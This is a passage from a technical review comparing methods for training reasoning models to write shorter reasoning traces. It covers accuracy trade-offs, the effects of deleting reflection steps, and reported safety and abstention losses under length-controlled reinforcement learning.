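| What the model learns | To recheck less and stop sooner | To reason in a condensed style | To leave out predictable steps |
| Source of the traces | The model itself | A larger or equal-sized reasoning model, rewritten by a compressor | The model itself |
| Use of correct answers | Choosing questions and ending traces | Choosing traces and rewarding the compressor | Rewarding the model in the second stage |
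| Treatment of rechecks | Discards and rewrites them | Prompt asks the compressor to keep corrections | Skips them if their entropy is low |

The entry on ConMax's source applies only to the 3B and 7B models. The 14B model was trained on traces from a 7B model, which may be one reason it lost the most accuracy.

ConCISE and ConMax trained on questions that a model had already answered correctly. On such questions most rechecks only confirm the work, so the training data contains few cases where a check corrects a mistake. A model could learn from this data that checking is rarely worthwhile, which is riskier on AIME than on GSM8K. The accuracy losses are consistent with this but don't prove it, because none of the three studies counted how many mistakes the models caught before and after training.

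*When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* found little difference between deleting reflection steps, where the model rechecks its work, and deleting other steps. Reflection steps made up 30.2% of the steps in its long training traces. The researchers kept the number of deleted steps fixed, varied how many of them were reflection steps, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the results. Accuracy varied by at most 2.3 points, with no consistent benefit from deleting more or fewer reflection steps. This is evidence against treating reflection as the main source of redundancy, at least when software deletes steps from finished traces. ConCISE instead has the model rewrite the step, so the text still connects.

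The same study found that models trained on shortened long traces remain wordier than their training data. When the researchers aimed to delete half the tokens from these traces, the trained model's responses to mathematics problems were 60% to 72% of their original length. When the training traces were already short before deletion, the figure was 49% to 53%. The length of the training data therefore poorly predicts how much shorter the model's responses will be.

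Few tests use unfamiliar tasks. ConCISE and ConMax both include GPQA, with mixed results. Li and colleagues tested their trained model only on mathematics. For medicine and history questions, they tested deletion from finished traces instead.

Other training methods have caused losses that such tests would miss. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined L1, which uses reinforcement learning to control length. One version lowered the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B handled safely from 68.8% to 58.8%, while the model's accuracy on multilingual questions rose from 65.9% to 68.2%. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same method reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the model recognised from 51.0% to 34.6%. A preference method designed to protect these behaviours did less damage, with 19.3% shorter reasoning and a safety score of 65.0%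 on Qwen3-8B. Nobody has published comparable results for ConCISE, ConMax or [SKIP] training, so their effects on these behaviours are unknown.
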